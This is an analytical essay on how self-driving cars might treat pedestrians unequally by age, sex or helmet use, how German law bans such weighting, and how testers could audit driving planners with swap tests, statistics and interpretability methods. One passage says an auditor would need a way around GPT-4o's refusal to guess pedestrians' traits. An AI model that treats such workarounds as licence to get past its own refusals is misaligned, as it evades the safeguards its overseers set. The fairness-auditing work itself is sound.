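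That distinction matters but is not very reassuring. The planner still gives weight to a child whom the software takes for an adult, but the car will predict that she will behave like an adult. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, a Cruise car in one test detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph. Cruise estimated that a potential collision with a child could occur once every 300 million miles. It said that it had since improved on that rate and that no such collision had happened on the road. At the same rate, all American traffic would have about 10,700 potential collisions with children a year.

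### From single images to a moving car

Miss rates on single images overstate how often a moving car would fail to detect a person, because the car takes many images of the same person as it approaches. These misses are not independent, since a car bonnet or an unusual posture that hides a child in one image will probably hide her in the next. A detector that missed a child in 28% of images would therefore miss her in ten images in a row more often than the roughly three times in a million expected if misses were independent.

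Requiring repeated detections also delays the car's reaction. Suppose the software passes a detection to the planner only after finding the person in three consecutive images, taken at ten per second. If misses are independent and occur at Faster R-CNN's rates, rounded to 7% for adults and 28% for children, this takes an average of 3.5 images for an adult and 6.0 for a child. The car therefore reacts to the child a quarter of a second later, travelling another 3.5 metres at 50 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and would have stopped just short of an adult in the same position, it hits the child at about 27 km/h.

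The three-image rule is invented, and real tracking software is more sophisticated. Still, the example shows how a gap in detection rates on single images can leave the car less time to react to some people, even if it eventually detects everyone. The car also has to use its earlier detections, which Uber's test car in Tempe failed to do.

Unequal detection probably doesn't violate letter c of section 1e(2) of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which bans weighting by personal characteristics, because failing to detect someone is hard to describe as weighting them. Letter a is more relevant because it requires a design meant to avoid and reduce harm, and a car that often fails to detect children is hard to reconcile with that duty.

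### The same impact, different injuries

Once a car has detected two people, accurate information about them can produce unequal treatment too. Tefft (2013), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, used American crashes from the 1990s to estimate how the risk of death rises with impact speed:

| Impact speed | Average risk of death |
|---|---|
| 24 mph | 10% |
| 33 mph | 25% |
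| 41 mph | 50% |
| 48 mph | 75% |
| 55 mph | 90% |

A 70-year-old's risk of death was about the same as that of a 30-year-old hit 12 mph faster. On the average curve, an extra 12 mph raises the risk from 10% to roughly 35%, so an impact that would kill 10% of 30-year-olds would kill about 35% of 70-year-olds. Cars and medical care have changed since the 1990s, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, but older people are still more fragile.

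The front of a car can hit a small child in the chest or head instead of the legs, so small children don't necessarily belong at the safe end of this curve.

The clearest evidence on sex differences in injury concerns people inside cars. Kahane (2013), in a study for the American road safety regulator, estimated that women were about 17% more likely to die than men of the same age in a similar impact. A 2022 update by Noh and colleagues put the gap at about 3% for cars from model years 2015 to 2020. Better belts and airbags seem to have removed most of the difference, so a harm model fitted to older crashes would overestimate it for newer cars.

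### A harm model with and without age

Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model leaves out age, so it uses one curve for all pedestrians and cyclists. This understates the danger to a 70-year-old and overstates it for a 30-year-old.

Suppose a car faces 1,000 choices in which it must hit either a 30-year-old or a 70-year-old at the same speed. With the risks above, the two kinds of model give these results:

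| | Model without age | Model with age |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-olds hit | 500 | 1,000 |
| 70-year-olds hit | 500 | 0 |
| Deaths of 30-year-olds | 50 | 100 |
| Deaths of 70-year-olds | 175 | 0 |
| **Total deaths** | **225** | **100** |

Using age directs every collision at the younger person, which prevents 125 deaths but doubles the number of 30-year-olds who die. The car would steer towards the younger person even when that makes a collision more likely. If one path has a 60% chance of hitting the 30-year-old and the other a 20% chance of hitting the 70-year-old, the risks of death are 6% and 7%, so the car takes the first path.

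A rule based on accurate estimates of who will die favours older people, while a rule that counts the years of life each person would lose favours the young. Most players of the Moral Machine wanted to favour the young.

Each model treats people equally by one measure. The model without age gives a collision with either person the same weight, but per unit of actual risk of death, the 70-year-old gets only about 0.29 (0.10 / 0.35) of the 30-year-old's weight. The model with age weights each percentage point of risk the same, so it gives the two collisions very different weights. A test for equal treatment would therefore give opposite results depending on whether it measured weight per collision or weight per unit of risk.

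### Two readings of the ban

On a strict reading, the German ban forbids any use of age in choosing whom to endanger, including in a harm estimate. The best evidence for this reading is that the ethics code and the government's memorandum on the Act both name physical constitution as a forbidden ground. Physical constitution includes frailty, which is why the model with age steers cars away from older people. The strict reading is also easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a written harm model has an age input. If age were allowed, a company could present a preference for one group as a prediction about injuries. The car would also have to guess ages from camera images and would sometimes be wrong.

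On a narrower reading, the ban forbids only ranking the worth of lives. A planner may then use age to predict injuries, as long as it gives every death equal weight. This reading is close to von Ungern-Sternberg's view. It fits the duties to reduce harm and to put human life first, because a car that underestimates the danger to older people will cause more deaths. It also fits the EU provision on taking road users' vulnerability into account, if vulnerability includes frailty.

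The narrower reading would probably lead to fewer deaths, but the strict reading fits the text better. In the example, the car hits the 30-year-old only because of her age. It is hard to argue that such a system provides for no weighting on the basis of personal characteristics just because the weighting happens inside an estimate of harm. If parliament wants cars to use accurate estimates, it should say so and specify which characteristics they may consider.

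Manufacturers can avoid part of the conflict by having cars take age into account before a danger to life becomes unavoidable. Until then, letter c does not stop a car from slowing down near someone who looks frail or very young, which is the kind of extra care that Cruise's documents discussed. On Tefft's figures, hitting a 70-year-old 12 mph more slowly reduces her risk to that of the 30-year-old, without shifting any of it to someone else.

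A manufacturer could also use the 70-year-old's curve for every pedestrian. That would make the car more careful around all of them without needing their ages, but it would not help the planner choose between two pedestrians.

A harm model with sex as an input would matter much less, because a car can rarely detect who is inside another vehicle, and a 3% difference would change its choice only when the two risks were almost equal.

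### The cyclist with a helmet

Accurate harm estimates can also penalise people for protecting themselves. Olivier and Creighton (2017), in *Bicycle Injuries and Helmet Use*, combined 40 studies and found that helmets were associated with 69% lower odds of serious head injury. A planner that detects helmets and minimises harm will therefore tend to hit a cyclist wearing one rather than one without, as in Goodall's example of the two motorcyclists.

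Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car must hit one of two cyclists, and that the harm is 0.20 without a helmet and 0.12 with one. The car chooses the lower harm and picks at random if the two are equal. One cyclist's expected harm then depends on what both of them wear:

| | The other cyclist has a helmet | The other cyclist has none |
|---|---|---|
| She wears a helmet | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| She wears none | 0 | 0.10 |

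Each cyclist is better off without a helmet, whatever the other does. But if both go without, each has an expected harm of 0.10, compared with 0.06 if both wear one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

A rule that favors hitting a helmeted cyclist over an unhelmeted one gives cyclists little practical reason to ride without a helmet, because they fall off, hit potholes and collide with ordinary cars far more often than a self-driving car has to choose between two of them. The stronger objection is that the rule would make careful people bear the risk created by others' lack of protection. The Munich planner's responsibility term is meant to do roughly the opposite, by giving less protection to people who create danger.

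A planner can avoid the problem by ignoring helmets, but this raises average harm from 0.12 to 0.16 when only one of the two cyclists wears a helmet. That increase seems acceptable. Ignoring age is harder to justify, because the gap in risk is much larger and the incentive argument doesn't apply to something people can't change.

Detection systems can also unintentionally disadvantage people who take safety precautions. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) tested whether high-visibility clothing helps cars detect pedestrians. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy wearing the clothing. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so some cars may have more trouble detecting a road worker in a reflective jacket than a person in ordinary clothes.

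## Testing a planner for forbidden weighting

A self-driving car might endanger older pedestrians more often than younger ones because it detects them later, predicts their movements badly or gives their risk less weight. A bystander could not tell which, but a tester with a simulator can change one detail of a scene at a time and see when the car drives differently. Researchers have begun to publish related tests of driving software, but Germany's licensing rules set no pass mark for the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics.

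### The swap test

The basic test has five steps:

1. Build a simulated scene in which the car cannot stop in time and must endanger one of two people, for example one in its lane and one to its left.
2. Let the planner drive, and record its path and the risk to each person.
3. Change one person's apparent age from 30 to 75, leave everything else alone (including the simulator's random numbers) and run the scene again.
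4. Exchange the two people's positions and repeat both runs. Otherwise, a planner that simply tends to swerve left would seem to disfavour whoever stood there.
5. Do the same in many other scenes, with different speeds, distances, streets and weather.

The tester should calculate the risks from the simulated events, using one harm formula for everyone, because the planner's own estimates may contain the bias. If the planner accepts a list of objects, the tester can also run each scene twice, once with the car's own perception software and once with everyone's true position. If a gap in risk disappears when the planner gets the true positions, unequal detection caused it. This check won't work on an end-to-end network.

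*RESFL* (2025), a study of detection rather than planning, shows how to prepare the people in such scenes. The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and assigned each pedestrian figure one of ten skin tones by eye. They then sampled the same number of frames for each combination of conditions, so that unequal sample sizes could not explain a difference in results.

### Estimating a weight from choices

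A swap test shows whether the car treats two people differently, but not by how much. To measure the difference, the tester varies the risks until the planner chooses each path half the time. For example, the tester could keep the younger person's risk at 0.10 and raise the older person's, perhaps by moving her closer to the car.

| Older person's risk | Equal weights: car steers towards her | Biased planner: car steers towards her |
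|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 71% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 79% |
| 0.12 | 33% | 65% |
| 0.14 | 21% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 13% | 37% |

The biased planner is indifferent when the older person's risk is 0.14 and the younger person's is 0.10. The older person's effective weight per unit of risk is therefore 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71.

With real results, the tester would fit a curve to all the runs. If P is the share of runs in which the car steers towards the older person, and R is each person's risk, a common choice is:

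ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(R_younger / R_older)

The older person's weight is then e^(−a/b). In the example, a is about 1.35 and b is 4, which again gives 0.71.

Some planners always take the same path in the same scene, so they switch abruptly at one level of risk. The tester can find that level by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Six halvings narrow a range of 0.08 to 0.16 to a width of 0.00125. The switching point may also reflect comfort or a preference for one side, so the tester needs a baseline with two people of the same age. If the planner switches at 0.11 for two 30-year-olds, the older person's weight is 0.11 / 0.14, or 0.79.

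Studies of written dilemmas usually report a gap in percentage points instead, such as the Moral Machine's 49 points in favour of the young. This measure is called the average marginal component effect (*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, 2026).

The measured effect of changing a person's age is a poor substitute for the planner's age weight, because it depends on which scenes the tester chose. Suppose a planner gives older people a weight of 0.71 and always takes the path with the lower weighted risk. If one person's risk is at least double the other's in every scene, changing an age never changes the path, and the measured effect is zero. A useful test needs many scenes in which the two risks are nearly equal.

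### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the car swerves away from younger people in 55% of runs and from older people in 50%. The number of runs needed per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs per group. Small differences quickly become expensive to detect:

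| Rates to tell apart | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 380 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |

The 1,560 scenes have to be different, because rerunning one scene on a deterministic planner would produce the same result every time.

The formula treats the two groups as separate samples, but a swap test runs each scene with both ages, so the tester can count the scenes in which the car's choice changes. Suppose making someone older turns the car towards her in 6% of scenes and away from her in 1%. The difference is still five percentage points, but about 220 pairs of runs would be enough to detect it.

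If a tester checks ten traits separately at the 5% level, an unbiased planner has about a 40% chance of failing at least one check. The tester should therefore use a stricter level for each check or choose the traits in advance.

Road crashes can't supply numbers like these. Waymo's cars had 16 injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, collecting 3,120 would take about 53 billion miles, and Waymo would replace the software many times along the way. Few of the crashes would involve a choice between two people, and no two would differ only in someone's age.

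A simulator can test thousands of conflicts without hurting anyone, but the planner might respond differently to a real person than to a simulated one. The ordinance by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr therefore requires testers to compare simulation tools with a representative selection of real trials and find no significant difference. This requirement is easier to meet with fewer trials. If a car swerved left in 15 of 30 runs on a test track and in 21 of 30 simulated runs, the gap of 20 percentage points would not be statistically significant. A simulator could pass that comparison and still be far too inaccurate to detect a five-point bias.

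### Which differences should count

Changing a person's age convincingly in a test also changes their height, posture, gait and likely behaviour, and the car needs some of this information to avoid hitting people. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists defining the fairness conditions as the first step of a fairness test, and warns that the right standard is hard to choose because different measures suit different uses. Germany's Road Traffic Act does not define personal characteristics, as Kriebitz and colleagues note, so the tester also has to decide which ones to check.

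A tester can at least change the features separately:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a gap could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Face, hair and clothing | Height and movement | The planner responds to apparent age |
| Walking speed | Appearance | The planner predicts movement, uses speed as a proxy for age, or both |
| Everything that usually changes with age | The rest of the scene | The total difference in treatment |

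A gap in the first row would be the best evidence of forbidden weighting, though the planner might have used grey hair to predict that someone would move slowly. The tester could make that explanation less likely by placing both people where neither can get out of the way, such as against a wall.

When testing for weighting by walking speed, estimating the weight is more informative than counting swerves, because even a planner with equal weights should avoid slow walkers more often. If a slow walker's weight per unit of risk is below one, the planner is doing more than predicting her movement. The tester also has to decide whether the harm formula should include frailty, because including it can reverse the result for older people.

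Testing for age weighting is harder with children than with older adults. A 30-year-old and a 75-year-old can be the same height, but an eight-year-old of adult height would look unlike anyone in the network's training data. Comparing a tall child with a short adult is more realistic, but it reveals little about how the planner treats small children.

Some systems treat age groups differently on purpose. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a simulated car that uses a vision model to classify pedestrians as children, adults or seniors. If the car expects a pedestrian not to yield, it applies braking rules for that age group, with deceleration from 0.2g to 1.0g. The car could fail a swap test for taking extra care near children, which many people would want it to do. Because the German ban covers only unavoidable danger to life, a tester should separate scenes with that danger from scenes in which the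 car can still stop.

### Published tests of driving software

The closest published equivalent is the written-scene test in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. Besides the large gaps in Qwen-3's answers, the paper reports that Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. The test was so large that some gaps of half a percentage point in GPT-4o's answers were statistically significant. A regulator would need to set a maximum acceptable gap, because a large enough test will find trivial ones.

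The method also misses some differences because the researchers recorded only the answer, yes or no, to which the model assigned the higher probability. If a word about the pedestrian had lowered the probability of stopping from 95% to 55%, the result would still have been "yes". Comparing the probabilities would have been more sensitive.

The researchers did not run the same test on images, because it is hard to find photographs of the same moment with different people in it. They relied instead on each vision model's guesses about the pedestrian's traits. GPT-4o refused to guess, so they left it out. Companies may have good reasons to make models refuse such questions, but an auditor would need a way around the refusal.

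Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, digitally removed one pedestrian from real camera frames and compared the paths that six publicly released driving networks planned with and without that person. One of the six was Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1.

The networks hardly reacted to the pedestrians. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the person would be. Restoring the pedestrian moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). In a related test, making a daytime image look like night moved the planned paths roughly two to four times as far as removing the pedestrian did.

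These results probably understate how well the networks would do on the road. The networks planned from recordings and no car followed the plans, so they couldn't correct their plans as the pedestrian got closer. One network had trained only in simulation. Still, the study shows why a tester has to confirm that a planner reacts to people at all before running a swap test. A network that ignores pedestrians will plan the same path for a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old, and so pass a test for equal treatment.

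The test also needs a control. If changing someone's age moves the path by 20 centimetres on average, and changing the colour of their jacket moves it by 18, very little of the effect is due to age. The test should also check whether the path moves towards the pedestrian or away from them. In a comparison at the cars' recorded speeds, Yang and colleagues found 121 cases in which the pedestrian's presence clearly moved the path. Clearance increased by at least half a metre in 43 of them and decreased by at least that much in 42.

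They also estimated how many frames each finding required. Fourteen frames were enough to show that lighting mattered more than the pedestrian, but detecting any useful response to danger would take between 57 and 1,326, depending on the network. Changing a person's age is subtler than removing the person, so detecting a response to it would probably take more frames.

Editing can also introduce errors that no one notices. *SparseWAM*, a 2026 paper on another driving model, mentions edits that leave the target partly visible or alter the road. For that study, two people checked that each image differed from the original only as intended. In a swap test, the checkers would also have to make sure that giving a person an older face had not changed the person's height or position.

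Neither the yielding benchmark nor the pedestrian-removal study made a car choose between two people, so neither measures the effective weight of one person against another.

### Looking inside the network

A swap test can miss a bias that appears only in scenes the tester never built. An inspector might therefore want to examine the network's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes a scene.

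One method is linear probing, which *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies to the car's own plans and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. Researchers leave the driving network unchanged, record its activations in many scenes and train a simple classifier to predict something from them. An inspector could train one to predict pedestrians' ages. If it succeeded, the activations would contain information about age, but this would not prove a breach, because the planner might not use the information or might use it only to predict movement.

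*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these things with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the neurons' activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, such as a red light.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tried this on a small planner with one front camera. They could identify the car's intended direction (straight, left or right) from groups of features with 98.3% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner receives that direction as an input.

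A harder test was whether the features affected driving. Gagvani and colleagues edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. They then amplified those features and measured the effect on braking. The change in a feature matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so the change in a feature accounted for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. They acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not reliably affect braking.

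If the link between a pedestrian's presence and braking is this weak, inspectors are unlikely to find a feature that reliably represents how much weight the planner gives an older pedestrian's life. For now, the method seems more useful for following up a failed swap test. An inspector could suppress a feature that responds to apparent age, rerun the scenes and see whether the gap shrinks.

### What German approval requires

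Under section 1f(3) of the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's current text, the manufacturer's declaration that its car obeys the ban is binding and must also appear in the operating manual. The federal motor transport authority grants a licence if the car meets the technical conditions and the manufacturer has made the declaration. A false declaration is therefore not enough for a lawful licence, but the Act doesn't specify how to test whether a car obeys the ban.

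The ordinance goes further, requiring in Annex 1 at least a simulated test of every requirement relevant to the car's operating area. Section 3(8) requires manoeuvres that comply with the ban, so on a plain reading someone has to test for forbidden weighting. But the annex's pass criteria cover matters such as emergency braking, lane changes and turning. For example, a car without standing or unbelted passengers must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if the car is approaching it at 50 km/h and the time to impact is above 1.41 seconds. The annex sets no comparable figure for the largest acceptable gap between two people's weights.

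The manufacturer writes the catalogue from which the authority selects test scenes, and the catalogue might not include any choice between people of different ages. For scenarios that the manufacturer's safety analysis identifies as dangerous, the annex requires at least three sets of parameters. Three runs can't establish bias, because a planner that chose between two people at random would steer towards the older one all three times in one test out of eight. The authority may demand more, including a full swap test as a condition of the licence.

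Section 5(5) gives the authority access to software and algorithms as part of market surveillance, the checks on vehicles after approval. When deciding on an application, the authority can request any further information it needs under section 3(3). It must revoke a licence if the manufacturer withheld data essential to the decision, so a company that found a large age gap and did not disclose it would run a serious risk of losing its licence.

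In late April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had a licence for driverless use, so nobody could learn from a completed approval how the authority checks the ban in practice.

Crash records will be of limited help. The 13 kinds of data that section 1g requires the car's keeper to store include speed, acceleration and software version, but not whom the car detected or how it rated their risk. According to the ordinance, the list is exhaustive. The authority may share non-personal data with universities for accident research, but researchers couldn't use these records alone to reconstruct a crash and replace the people in it with others.

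For that, the car would have to save its sensor data from the last few seconds, including images of bystanders. Storing only positions, speeds and risk estimates would protect their privacy better, and if the planner has a written cost function, that would be enough to recalculate its choice. Recalculating an end-to-end network's choice would still require the images.
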